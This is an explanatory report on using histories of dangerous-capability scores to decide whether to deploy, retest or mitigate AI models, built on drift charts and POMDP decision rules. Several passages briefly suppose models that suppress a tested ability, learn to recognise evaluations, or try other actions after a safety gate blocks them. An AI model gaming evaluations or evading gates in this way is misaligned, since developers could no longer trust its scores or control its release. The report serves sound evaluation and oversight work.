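A history of scores can still reveal changes that a single test would miss. Truong and colleagues estimate the "safety ability" of successive versions of GPT-3.5 on a benchmark. The estimate rose from −0.63 in January 2023 to 0.99 in June, then fell to 0.02 in November. Truong and colleagues exclude safety evaluation from their general framework because the right answer often depends on context and values. This example therefore supports tracking a score over time, but it does not measure dangerous capability.

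### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated cyberattacks. Anthropic had not tried to lower the score, but we can still ask whether the model changed or only its score did.

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the first checkpoint completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt. It did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack involving industrial control systems. A newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

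The rise from three to six could be due to chance. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, a difference at least this large would occur about 37 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). The 95 per cent intervals for the two rates are wide, at 7 to 65 per cent for the first checkpoint and 26 to 88 per cent for the second. If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, AISI would have needed about 42 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

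The newer checkpoint may still be more capable. Its success on Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement, although three completions are also weak evidence on their own. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines results from several cyber benchmarks and describes the version released in April as much stronger than an early internal checkpoint. If these are the checkpoints that AISI tested, the improvement was probably real. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what the best models can do. That is plausible given all the evidence, but the scores on The Last Ones alone would not establish it.

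The case also shows a weakness in relying on an earlier assessment until a new version is clearly more capable, as Google DeepMind's framework allows. With ten attempts per version, even a doubled success rate may not look like a clear change. Counting the steps completed in each attempt would give more information than counting full completions, because it would distinguish an attempt that stops at step 30 from one that stops at step 5.

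### Detecting drift after release

A developer may also want to know whether a deployed system is gradually becoming more dangerous. Quality engineers have a similar problem with machines that slip out of adjustment. On a Shewhart chart, they plot each measurement and investigate if one falls more than three standard deviations from its normal average. Like a threshold gate, the basic chart judges every point alone. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up small deviations. For upward drift, the engineer calculates

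new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + deviation − *k*)

where the deviation is in standard deviations. The engineer investigates when the total exceeds a limit *h*. Subtracting *k* each time keeps ordinary variation from building up into an alarm. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best *k* is half the shift the engineer wants to detect, a result that comes from the chart's connection with Wald's test.

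The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the average number of observations before each chart raises an alarm, with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

| Shift in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | CUSUM with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

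CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation with less than a quarter as many observations as a Shewhart chart, and it also raises fewer false alarms. In the running example, this shift would move an acceptable model's average score from 10 to 13. With one run a month, a Shewhart chart would take more than three and a half years on average to detect it, and CUSUM would take about ten months. If the average suddenly jumped to 20, the Shewhart chart would usually raise an alarm within two runs. According to the chapter, engineers often use both charts for this reason.

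The head start is useful after a repair that may not have worked. The engineer starts the running total at half the alarm limit instead of zero, so a remaining fault triggers an alarm sooner. An AI developer could do the same after a mitigation. If the new scores are good, the total soon falls back towards zero.

These figures assume that errors are independent and that the engineer knows the normal average and spread. Both charts detect changes in the score, whatever the cause. A new grader that marks more generously could set off an alarm even though the model is the same, so the developer should also run the test on a stored copy of the original release. If that copy's score rises too, the test has probably changed.

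Most deployed language models do not learn from their users. The developer fixes the weights, tests the model, releases it and later replaces it with a new version. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026) considers what would happen if models kept updating their weights during use, which it says is not yet happening at scale in the most advanced models. A coding assistant might learn about software attacks from security researchers who had good reasons to discuss them. It might also learn that users who object to a refusal are usually honest, and start to refuse less often. In both cases, the model in use would differ from the one evaluated before release.

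A transition step can give an evaluation an expiry date. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent probability of being dangerous at release, and each month an acceptable model has a 2 per cent chance of becoming dangerous. Without new evidence, the probability that the model is dangerous passes the example's limit of about 9 per cent in the third month. If the monthly chance is 0.5 per cent, the probability passes the limit in the ninth month. Nobody has good estimates of these rates for a model that learns in use, but a developer has to assume something about them whenever it decides how long to rely on an old test.

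The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may move from its tested state before it is evaluated again, and keeping detailed logs of what it has learned. It also hopes researchers will learn to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, though it says the tools for this are not mature. More frequent testing would not fully solve the problem. A model that learns from all its interactions would also learn from the tests, and its scores might improve because it had learned to recognise them.

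## How does a belief-based rule choose between deploying, retesting and mitigating?

A transition step gives the developer a belief about the model, which a rule must then turn into a decision. In the running example, a model scored 16, went through a mitigation that works half the time and then scored 14. The probability that it is dangerous is now 29 per cent, well above the limit of about 9 per cent, so the developer should not deploy it yet. But that limit comes from comparing only two actions, deploying the model and holding it permanently. The developer could also run another test or try another mitigation, and the value of either depends on what the developer would do with the result.

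### The parts of a POMDP

A POMDP describes this kind of choice. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, defines one by seven parts.

| Part | In a deployment decision | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| States | What the model can actually do | Dangerous or acceptable |
| Actions | The developer's options | Deploy, hold, test, mitigate |
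| Transition probabilities | How each action may change the model | A mitigation makes a dangerous model acceptable half the time; the other actions change nothing |
| Observations | Possible scores | 0 to 100 solved tasks |
| Observation probabilities | How likely each score is in each state | Success rates of 20 and 10 per cent |
| Running costs | The price of each step | 0.05 for each test |
| Final costs | The loss from the last decision | 10 for a false pass, 1 for a false block |

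The price of 0.05 is new. It makes a test cost a twentieth as much as wrongly blocking an acceptable model.

At each step, the decision-maker chooses an action and incurs a loss. The state may then change, and the decision-maker sees a noisy signal of the new state. Krishnamurthy's introductory example is a machine that wears out. The operator sees whether each product is good or bad, but not the machine's condition, and must decide whether to keep using the machine or replace it. Replacement always works, so the operator can then ignore the old machine's record. A mitigation is more like a repair that may fail, so the model's earlier scores still matter.

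*Optimal Sequential Decision-Making for Error Propagation Mitigation in Digital Twins* (Najafi and Mirzaei, 2026) models repairs of this kind in a digital twin, a virtual copy of a physical system that is kept up to date with the system's data. The twin can develop several kinds of fault, and each corrective action returns it to normal with a probability that depends on the fault. If the action fails, the fault develops as it would have without the action. The repair probability has the same role as the chance that a mitigation works.

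Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, applies a POMDP to a different AI governance decision, in which an organisation must choose how much weight to give an AI system's recommendation and how much to give one from a process it already trusts. The organisation can change this weighting at every step, whereas a developer that publishes a model cannot take it back.

### Why the belief is enough

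The record of tests and actions grows with every step, but in a POMDP the decision-maker can replace it with the current belief and still make the best possible decisions. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) credits Striebel with proving this for a wide class of problems. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) was one of the early works to formulate such problems. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) showed that the best achievable result is a function of the belief made up of straight-line pieces, which made exact calculation possible.

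Future scores and losses depend on the model's current state and what the developer does next. If the developer knew that the model was dangerous, its earlier scores would not help predict its later ones. Earlier scores matter only because the developer doesn't know the state, and the belief already includes all the information they provide about it. Therefore, for any given plan, two records that lead to the same belief give the same probability of each possible future.

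This works only if the state includes everything that persists from one step to the next. If the developer uses the same grader every time and that grader may be lenient, the earlier scores are evidence about the grader as well as the model, which the probability of danger alone does not capture. The developer can instead define four states rather than two, so that the state includes both whether the model is dangerous and whether the grader is lenient. Similarly, if a mitigation is less likely to work after an earlier one has failed, the state has to include which mitigations the developer has tried. The best action may also depend on how many more tests the developer can run.

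### The Bellman equation

To compare actions, the developer needs to know what each one costs now and what it is likely to lead to. The Bellman equation adds the two together:

V(*b*) = the minimum over actions *a* of [ *c*(*b*, *a*) + Σₛ P(*s* | *b*, *a*) × V(*b*′) ]

Here *b* is the current probability that the model is dangerous. V(*b*) is the lowest expected total cost from this point on, assuming the developer makes the best choice now and at every later step. The term *c*(*b*, *a*) is the expected immediate cost of action *a*. P(*s* | *b*, *a*) is the probability of seeing score *s* after that action, and *b*′ is the developer's belief after seeing that score. The sum over all possible scores is the average future cost.

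Deploying a model and holding it for good both end the process, so neither has a future term. The expected loss is 10*b* for deploying and 1 − *b* for holding. For a test, it is 0.05 plus the average of V over the beliefs the test could lead to. For a mitigation, it is the loss from the mitigation itself plus V at the belief given by the transition step.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so the developer works backwards. When no tests remain, V(*b*) is the smaller of 10*b* and 1 − *b*. The developer uses those values to work out V when one test remains, then two, and so on.

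### One step by hand

At a 29 per cent probability of danger, the expected loss is 2.89 from deploying the model and 0.71 from holding it permanently. Suppose the developer can run one more 100-task test before deciding. A score of 12 or less would bring the probability of danger below the limit, so the developer would deploy the model. With a higher score, the developer would hold it.

| Source of cost | Calculation | Expected cost |
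|---|---|---|
| Price of the test | | 0.05 |
| Deploying a dangerous model | 0.29 × 2.5% × 10 | 0.07 |
| Holding an acceptable model | 0.71 × 19.8% × 1 | 0.14 |
| Total | | 0.26 |

Testing is the best of the three options, and would remain so if running the test added no more than about 0.50 to the expected loss. That is the difference between the expected loss from holding (0.71) and the expected loss from mistakes after the test (0.21). A perfect test would save the full 0.71, because the developer would then make no mistakes.

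Najafi and Mirzaei use a similar comparison to decide whether better measurements are worthwhile. In their simulations, a rule based only on noisy signals achieved about 95 per cent of the performance of one based on the true state, so better measurements could have added at most about 5 per cent.

A test is useful only if some result could change the decision. For instance, if a mitigation may have suppressed the ability instead of removing it, even a score of zero on the same suite can leave the probability of danger well above the limit. The developer would then hold the model whatever the score, so it has no reason to repeat the suite. A retraining check could change the decision, so it might be worth running.

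If the developer can run a second extra test when the result of the first is unclear, the backwards calculation gives a different rule for the first test.

| Score on the first extra test | If it is the only one | If one more is available |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | deploy | deploy |
| 10–12 | deploy | test again |
| 13–17 | hold | test again |
| 18 or more | hold | hold |

The expected total cost falls from 0.26 to 0.14, although the developer would run the second test only 46 per cent of the time. A score of 11 justifies deployment when the developer can get no more evidence, but not when another test costs only 0.05. The saving would be smaller if the runs shared some of their error.

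### A cut-off on the belief

A belief-based rule also has cut-offs, but they apply to the probability that the model is dangerous. With one optional test left, the developer deploys the model if this probability is low enough, holds it if the probability is high enough, and tests it if the probability falls in between. The cut-offs depend on the price of the test.

| Price of a test | Deploy below | Hold above |
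|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8% | 85% |
| 0.20 | 2.7% | 61% |
| 0.50 | 6.2% | 29% |
| 0.77 or more | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The familiar limit of about 9 per cent appears in the last row, where testing is too expensive to be worthwhile. A developer with a cheap and informative test should therefore demand much stronger evidence before deploying. At a probability of 5 per cent, for instance, deploying is better than withholding the model permanently, but testing it first is better still.

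The cut-off on the belief stays the same, so the score needed to reach it changes with the record. The following scores apply to a final test, after which the developer must either deploy or hold.

| Record before the final test | Probability of danger | Highest score that justifies deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 11 |
| Scored 8, unchanged since | 0.5% | 18 |
| Scored 16, unchanged since | 77% | 10 |
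| Scored 20, unchanged since | 99% | 6 |
| Scored 16, then a mitigation that works half the time | 38% | 12 |

A fixed cut-off of 11 would be right for a model with no previous scores, too strict for one that had just scored 8 and too lenient for one that had scored 20. The mitigation raises the required score from 10 to 12 because it gives the developer reason to think the model has improved.

The developer could publish this table before testing starts. An outsider could then check whether the developer followed it, as with a fixed cut-off, but would also need to see every earlier score and know what happened to the model between tests.

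### When is a mitigation worth trying?

The developer needs to adjust the losses in the running example slightly before using them to compare mitigations. Each loss is measured against the best decision for the model as it is, so holding a dangerous model and deploying an acceptable one both have zero loss. This works while the model stays the same, but it leaves out the benefit of a mitigation that turns a model the developer would have had to hold into one it can deploy.

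To include that benefit, suppose deploying an acceptable model is worth 1, deploying a dangerous one is worth −10, and holding any model is worth 0. The differences between deploying and holding are the same as before, so the limit stays at about 9 per cent. Suppose also that a new mitigation subtracts 0.10 from a plan's value and works half the time. The table compares five plans for the model with a 29 per cent probability of danger.

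| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deploy now | −2.18 |
| Hold for good | 0 |
| Test, then deploy or hold | 0.45 |
| Mitigate, test, then deploy or hold | 0.53 |
| Test and deploy at 10 or less; otherwise mitigate, test again, then deploy or hold | 0.61 |

If the developer has time for only one test, it should mitigate first, provided that the mitigation itself adds a loss of less than about 0.18. Under the original losses, the mitigation would have seemed worth an added loss of only about 0.04.

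The last plan does better because the developer pays for the mitigation only when the first score is above 10, which happens 58 per cent of the time. It also benefits from a second test. A single cut-off could not describe this plan, because a score of 11 leads to mitigation on the first test but may lead to deployment on the second.

The assumption that the mitigation works half the time may be too optimistic for a model that has already been through one mitigation. The table also does not account for suppression.

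### When are the best rules simple?

When the only options are deploying, holding and testing, the best rule always has the form described above, with one range of beliefs for deployment and one for holding. The proof uses the fact that information cannot hurt a developer who uses it well. Suppose deployment is best at probabilities of 2 and 6 per cent, and a developer's probability is 4 per cent. If the developer could learn whether the right figure was 2 or 6, it would deploy either way. It cannot do better without that information, so deployment is also best at 4 per cent. The range of beliefs for deployment therefore has no gaps, and the same argument applies to holding.

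The argument applies only to actions whose expected loss is linear in the belief. Deploying the model and permanently withholding it both meet this condition because they end the process. A mitigation may not, because its expected loss depends on what the developer does next, which varies with the belief. The best rule can then alternate between actions in counterintuitive ways as the belief changes.

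*Quality Control under Markovian Deterioration* (Ross, 1971) studies an early example from manufacturing. A production process starts in a good state and may slip into a bad one. In each period, the operator can produce an item without inspecting it, produce and inspect an item, or stop to repair the process. Inspection reveals the true state. One would expect the operator to produce without inspecting when the probability of the bad state is low, inspect when it is moderate and repair when it is high.

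Ross showed that a fourth range is sometimes necessary. In an example from Ross's 1968 report of the same title, the process has a 10 per cent chance of going bad in each period. Producing an item without inspection costs 4 if the process is bad and nothing if it is good. Producing an item with inspection costs 6, and a repair costs 10. With eight periods left and future costs counting almost as much as present ones, the best rule is as follows:

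| Probability that the process is bad | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 40.4% | produce without inspecting |
| 40.4–48.9% | inspect |
| 48.9–52.1% | produce without inspecting |
| Above 52.1% | repair |

In the third range, the operator will repair the process in the next period anyway. Delaying the repair by one period saves about 2.1, and the expected cost of one more uninspected item is about 2.0. An inspection would cost more than it was likely to save. At slightly lower probabilities, an inspection is worth its cost because it is more likely to show that the process is fine and needs no repair.

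Ross's rule has at most four ranges because his inspections are perfect. The 1976 paper *Markovian Deterioration with Uncertain Information* reached the same maximum for a process with more than two states, under certain conditions on how it deteriorates. When tests are noisy, the best rule can have more than four ranges. Monahan describes a problem in which the decision-maker can accept the current reward and stop, pay for a test that gives more information about it, or give it up and wait for the next one. As the probability that the reward is good increases, the best action can change from waiting to testing, then back to waiting, testing, waiting and finally stopping.

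That problem resembles a developer's choice between releasing the current version of a model, testing it again and moving on to the next version. If the developer assumed that its rule must have a single range for testing, it could choose the wrong action at some beliefs. The loss may be small, as Monahan suggests in writing that simpler rules may be good enough once the effort of calculation is counted. In Ross's example, the two actions cost the same at each boundary, so misplacing a boundary slightly adds little to the cost.

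Several authors have looked for conditions under which the best rule is simple. According to Albright's *Structural Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (1979), the best action changes in only one direction as the belief improves if there are two states, the actions mainly improve the system rather than inspect it, and some other reasonable conditions hold. A developer choosing among mitigations of different strengths might meet these conditions, but one choosing between mitigating and testing would not. *A Markov Quality Control Process Subject to Partial Observation* extends some of Ross's results to imperfect inspections and gives conditions on inspection quality under which a particularly simple rule is best.

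When a model can be in three or more states, two beliefs can be hard to rank. For example, if a model may be acceptable, openly dangerous or dangerous with its ability suppressed, a 20 per cent chance of open danger is not clearly better or worse than a 30 per cent chance of suppressed danger. Lovejoy (1987), in *Some Monotonicity Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, ranked beliefs by likelihood ratios. With the states ordered from best to worst, one belief is worse than another if it gives higher odds to the worse state in every pair of states, but some pairs of beliefs can't be ranked this way.

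Under this ranking, Lovejoy found conditions under which the best achievable result moves in only one direction as the belief gets worse, and conditions under which the best rule for a simple machine-replacement problem does the same. For more general problems, he proved only that the best rule lies on one side of another rule that is easy to calculate. *Myopic Bounds for Optimal Policy of POMDPs* (Krishnamurthy and Pareek, 2014) relaxed these conditions and bounded the best rule from both sides. Where the two bounds give the same action, the decision-maker knows that action is best without solving the full problem.

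### The cost of an exact solution

The running example is easy to solve because the belief is a single number. A developer can divide the range from 0 to 100 per cent into 1,000 steps and apply the Bellman equation to each, working backwards from the last decision. With 101 possible scores, this takes about 100,000 belief updates for each remaining test, which an ordinary computer can do almost instantly.

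Exact methods for larger problems keep a list of straight lines, each giving the cost of one complete plan at every belief. V is the lowest of these lines at each point. If the list for the next step contains *G* lines, the list for the current step can contain up to

number of actions × *G*^(number of possible observations)

With five actions and 101 possible scores, a list that starts with one line grows to five after one step and up to 5¹⁰², or about 10⁷¹, after two. Most of these lines are never the lowest, so algorithms remove them as they go, but in the worst case none can be removed. Krishnamurthy notes that solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, so probably no method is fast for every case.

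The developer could reduce the number of lines by grouping scores. If it recorded only whether a score was low, medium or high, two steps would produce at most 625 lines. It would lose some information, but not much if it placed the boundaries between groups where its decisions were likely to change.

Additional states are harder to avoid. If a developer tests for ten dangerous abilities, and the model may have or lack each one, there are 1,024 possible states. If the abilities are unrelated and each test measures only one, the developer can update its belief about each ability separately. But it must make one decision about the whole model, so the value of another cyber test depends on the biology results. If the model's knowledge of biology already makes it too dangerous to release, a good cyber score will not change the decision.

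Krishnamurthy describes several approximations, including one by Lovejoy that keeps only the lines that are best at selected beliefs. Leaving out plans can only raise the calculated cost, so this gives an upper limit on the lowest achievable cost. Joining the exact costs at the selected beliefs with straight lines gives a lower limit. If the two limits are close, the developer would gain little from a better solution.

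Point-based methods instead focus on beliefs that are likely to occur. They simulate many sequences of actions and observations, collect the beliefs that result, and improve the rule at those points. Najafi and Mirzaei use one of these methods for their digital twin. Other methods simplify the description of the belief, or base decisions on only the last few observations and actions. Monahan attributes an algorithm that uses only recent observations and actions to Platzman. It would give a developer a rule such as "decide from the last two scores and any mitigation between them", and a limit on how much worse the rule could perform than the best one.

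All these methods take the probabilities and costs as given. For a developer, errors in those inputs could easily matter more than errors in the solution. Ross considered how to estimate one of them, the chance that a process goes bad in each period. If inspectors check the process *n* periods after they last knew it was good, and find it still good in a share *f* of cases, then

estimated chance of going bad per period = 1 − *f*^(1/*n*)

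If nine out of ten deployed models were still acceptable after six months, the estimated rate at which models become unacceptable would be about 1.7 per cent a month. Ten models would be too few for a precise estimate, though, and an AI developer has only another noisy score to judge whether each model is still acceptable, whereas Ross's inspectors can see the true state.

If the developer is unsure of an input, Ross's approach is to treat it as another unknown. The belief then covers both the state of the process and the rate at which it goes bad, and every result updates both. A developer could treat the success rate of its mitigations the same way, but this would make the problem larger to solve.

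### Releases that cannot be undone

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, but it can still release a model it has held back. This is a reason to wait only if the developer expects to learn something in the meantime.

Suppose the probability of danger is 5 per cent and a final test would take a month. Waiting causes a loss of 0.10 if the model is acceptable. Deploying a dangerous model causes a loss of 1 during the month and another 10 if it remains in use afterwards. The developer could release the weights now, test the model first, or offer hosted access now and withdraw it if the test goes badly. After the test, the best cut-off is 15.

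| | Publish weights now | Test first, then decide | Host now, test, withdraw if necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm during the month | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Cost of delay | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Price of the test | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expected mistakes afterwards | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Publishing the weights has the highest expected loss because the developer can't act on the test result afterwards. Hosted access has a slightly lower expected loss than waiting because the developer can withdraw it. But if a dangerous model would cause a loss of more than 1.9 in the first month, testing first would be better. Withdrawing access stops further use but doesn't undo earlier harm, so a hosted release can also be partly irreversible. If there were no test to wait for, a month's delay would add a loss of 0.10 and leave the developer with the same decision.

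The figure of 0.71 for holding the model in the earlier example likewise applies only if the developer never releases it. A developer that holds the model for a month while building a better test incurs only the loss from the delay, and can still deploy the model if the test goes well.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies irreversible decisions on a smaller scale. An AI agent proposes actions such as sending an email or transferring money, and a gate must allow or block each one before it takes effect. The gate cannot enforce some rules without blocking legitimate actions. One example is a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow, and it cannot reverse the payment once it has gone through.

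Ray also shows that a one-step threshold is enough when blocking an action has no effect on what the agent does later. The best gate then compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold, and its error rates can be measured in advance on a fixed set of examples. If the agent responds to a block by trying something else, those error rates may no longer apply, and finding the best gate requires a model of the agent's response and a belief that changes with it. Retraining a model after a bad score raises a similar problem. The original cut-off's 8 per cent false-pass rate applies to dangerous models that have not been retrained in response to the test, and the rate may be higher for those that have.

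## Do belief-based rules beat cut-offs when the two are compared?

In theory, the best belief-based rule does at least as well on average as any threshold gate, provided the developer has the right probabilities and losses. A developer that keeps the whole record can ignore the earlier scores and apply the gate, so the best rule that uses the record has an expected loss no higher than the best gate's. In a POMDP, a belief-based rule achieves this lowest expected loss.

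This guarantee holds on average, so the belief-based rule will sometimes get a decision wrong that the gate gets right. Suppose an acceptable model in the running example scores 20 through very bad luck, then scores 10 on a second run. A gate with the best cut-off, 11, correctly deploys it. A developer that uses both scores calculates a 68 per cent probability that the model is dangerous and holds the model back.

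The guarantee also allows for a gain of zero. A developer with only one score has no record to use, and earlier scores don't help if nothing about the model has carried over since. A comparison therefore needs to measure how large the gain is.

### What makes the gain large or small?

The comparison depends most on how quickly the model changes. Suppose the developer in the running example runs the suite twice and decides after the second run. The model may switch type between runs, with equal probability in either direction. The gate applies its best cut-off to the latest score, while the belief-based rule uses both scores and the correct probability of a switch.

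| Chance that the model switched type | Expected loss, gate | Expected loss, belief-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

If the model stays the same, using the first score cuts the expected loss by about two thirds. A 10 per cent chance of a switch halves that reduction, and at 50 per cent the first score gives no information about the current model.

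How much earlier scores help also depends on how noisy each score is. With a suite of 400 tasks, the gate's expected loss would already be below 0.01, so an earlier score could hardly reduce it. With only 25 tasks, using the latest score alone would give an expected loss of 0.48, barely better than never deploying a model. Using four such scores from an unchanged model would lower the loss to 0.21.

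The second score reduces expected loss by more when a false pass is worse than a false block. If a false pass were no worse, the second score in the table's first row would reduce expected loss by about 0.05 instead of 0.15, although that would still be a reduction of about 70 per cent. Cheap retests help because a developer with a record can also decide when to stop testing. In the earlier example of an optional second test, that option nearly halved the expected total loss.

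Comparing a belief-based rule with a badly placed cut-off can easily exaggerate the value of the record. The original gate, with its cut-off at 14, has an expected loss of 0.44. A belief-based rule that uses two scores from an unchanged model lowers this to 0.07. About 60 per cent of the improvement comes from taking the losses into account, which the developer could also do by moving the cut-off to 11. The rest comes from the earlier score.

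### A simulation of investment decisions

Dixon compared a POMDP policy with five simpler policies for deciding how much weight to give an AI system's investment recommendations. At each step, the AI system recommended a portfolio and reported its confidence, and an established process made its own recommendation. The hidden state was the condition of the market, not the ability of the AI system.

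All six policies used the same simulated markets and the same Bayesian filter, the calculation that updates the belief, and differed only in how they set the AI system's weight. Static delegation kept the weight constant, the confidence threshold based it on the AI system's reported confidence, and another policy used only the system's past reliability. Bayesian shrinkage shifted weight quickly towards the established process when the AI system did badly. The "SR11-7 style" policy imitated US banking guidance on the risks of relying on models.

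Dixon ran 100 simulations in each of four regimes, in which the AI system was persistently poor, fragile, improving or good. The table gives each policy's average rank across the regimes, where 1 is best. The investment rank uses the Sharpe ratio, which measures returns relative to their volatility. The governance rank uses a score that rewards value from the AI system. The score penalises relying on the system when the risk is high, and also penalises frequent changes and interventions.

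| Policy | Overall rank | Governance rank | Investment rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP | 2.125 | 1.25 | 3.00 |
| Bayesian shrinkage | 2.875 | 2.50 | 3.25 |
| SR11-7 style | 3.000 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Confidence threshold | 3.625 | 4.25 | 3.00 |
| Reliability only | 4.375 | 5.25 | 3.50 |
| Static delegation | 4.750 | 5.25 | 4.25 |

The POMDP policy came first overall but tied with the confidence threshold on investment, so its whole lead over the threshold comes from the governance score. The POMDP policy chooses actions to maximise an objective much like that score, whereas the confidence threshold does not. The result therefore shows that planning for a goal helps to achieve it, but not that the POMDP policy made better decisions by some independent standard.

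The threshold also relies on the AI system's self-assessment, which can be badly wrong, whereas a gate on evaluation scores uses dangerous-capability tests that measure what the model does. Some of the threshold's poor governance rank may come from this weak input rather than from ignoring the past.

Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. When the AI system was persistently poor, Bayesian shrinkage had a governance score of −0.0016, against −0.0022 for the POMDP policy. When the system was fragile, the POMDP policy beat the SR11-7 style by 0.048 to 0.039. Its lead was much larger when the system was improving, at 0.056 to 0.008. Dixon concludes that simple rules are good enough when quality is stable and poor, and that sequential planning is most useful when quality is uncertain or changing. This is compatible with the running example, where fast change makes old scores less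 valuable. Dixon's policies all worked from the same belief, so the simulation compares ways of acting on a belief and doesn't test the value of keeping a record.

The market state with the highest probability in the belief was the true state only 54.6 per cent of the time. This may not be a serious fault, since a POMDP policy uses the probability of every state and can act cautiously when none is clearly the most likely. But the policy works well only if those probabilities are accurate, and the 54.6 per cent figure doesn't show whether they are.

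In another set of 500 simulations per scenario, Dixon compared the POMDP policy with simply following the AI system. When a fragile system failed, following it lost 2.5 per cent a year on average, while the POMDP policy gained 5.6 per cent. When the system was excellent, following it gained 8.9 per cent and the POMDP policy gained only 6.1 per cent. The policy's caution protected it from a bad AI system but gave up some of the benefit of a good one. A strict release rule makes a similar trade-off, with fewer false passes but more false blocks.

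Dixon then replayed the policy on historical market data, without the five rivals. As Dixon improved the quality of the AI system's evidence, the policy raised the system's weight from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended. Yet the resulting portfolio performed worse, with its Sharpe ratio falling from 1.54 to −0.08.

Simulations can also favour a belief-based rule by giving it the correct model of the world. In Najafi and Mirzaei's study of faults in digital twins, the POMDP predicts faults using the same transition rates that generate them in the simulation, whereas a developer has only estimates of such rates.

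### Where the tests are placed

No rule can make up for tests that would not detect the danger. Bova and colleagues did not compare decision rules, but their model shows how much depends on which levels of danger the tests cover. Each level has a sensitivity, *r*, which describes how readily the tests detect danger at that level. If the sensitivity is constant above a threshold, then

chance of missing the crossing = *e*^(−*r* × distance beyond the threshold)

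Tests with a sensitivity of 0.5, for instance, have a 61 per cent chance of missing a model one unit past the threshold and a 37 per cent chance of missing one that is two units past it.

In the main illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. Strong tests have a sensitivity of 2 and weak ones 0.5. Sensitivity may also drop to 0.1 at some levels, perhaps because evaluators could not afford to build the tests. The formula gives the following chances that, when danger reaches 10, the tests still have not detected that it has crossed the threshold.

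| Levels with good coverage | Crossing missed, strong tests | Crossing missed, weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| All levels | under 0.1% | 8% |
| Below 6 only | 9% | 41% |
| Above 6 only | under 0.1% | 12% |

Tests that stop just above the threshold are the worst at detecting a crossing, because they give evaluators few chances to notice a model that has gone well past it. Testing only above 6 eventually detects most crossings, but about one unit of progress later than testing at all levels. It also gives evaluators a poor idea of how dangerous models are below the threshold.

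These figures determine how much a clean record lowers the probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose a model is equally likely to be at level 10 or below the threshold, and weak tests have not detected a crossing. If the tests cover all levels, the probability that the model is dangerous is about 8 per cent, low enough to deploy it under the losses in the running example. If the tests cover only levels below 6, the probability is 29 per cent and the developer should hold it. The record is the same in both cases, so a developer using a belief-based rule can distinguish them only if it knows how sensitive its tests are.

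Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the estimated level of current models and tests for more severe dangers. If evaluators test only near the current level, their errors build up, because they underestimate current models, use that estimate to predict future ones, and place the next tests too low. If they test only whether models have crossed a distant threshold, they may not see models approaching it, and so have little time to prepare. Bova and colleagues also advise building good tests early, since a late start means spending more in less time and with less information about the trend.

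Their estimate is the highest level of danger detected so far, so it can rise but never fall. This works only if tests never give false alarms and models only become more dangerous. Neither condition holds in the running example. A developer who blocked any model whose highest score was above 14 would block 20 per cent of acceptable models after three runs. A successful mitigation would also leave the highest score unchanged.

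The model is hard to apply to real tests. Bova and colleagues considered published evaluations of scheming (pursuing hidden goals by deception) and of software automation, but found it hard to convert the results into sensitivities. Their numbers are illustrations, and the advice to spread tests across levels is more dependable than any particular percentage.

### What a final snapshot leaves out

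A record can also show how fast models are improving. Suppose a developer in the running example tests a model after each of three stages of training. Scores of 8, 11 and 14 suggest that the next score will be about 17, while scores of 14, 14 and 14 suggest no change. A gate treats both cases alike because the latest score is 14 in each. The trend in the first record is weak evidence, though, because the estimated rise of 3 points per stage has a standard error of about 2.5.

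Long's paper for the 2026 ICML conference, *Bayesian Frontier-Evaluation Testing Under Repeated Top-k Reporting*, studies the same problem for public leaderboards. These often list only the best few systems at each date. Long asks what readers can infer from such partial lists about the frontier (the best performance available) and about when it will level off near the top of the scale.

In a related paper, *Bayesian Inference and Decision Audits for Public Archives of Frontier AI Evaluations* (2026), Long constructed an example with 1,000 systems in which one final snapshot fits two different histories. The frontier comes within 0.05 of the ceiling at time 23 in one history and at time 75 in the other. Earlier snapshots could show which history is right, but more data of the same kind as the final snapshot could not.

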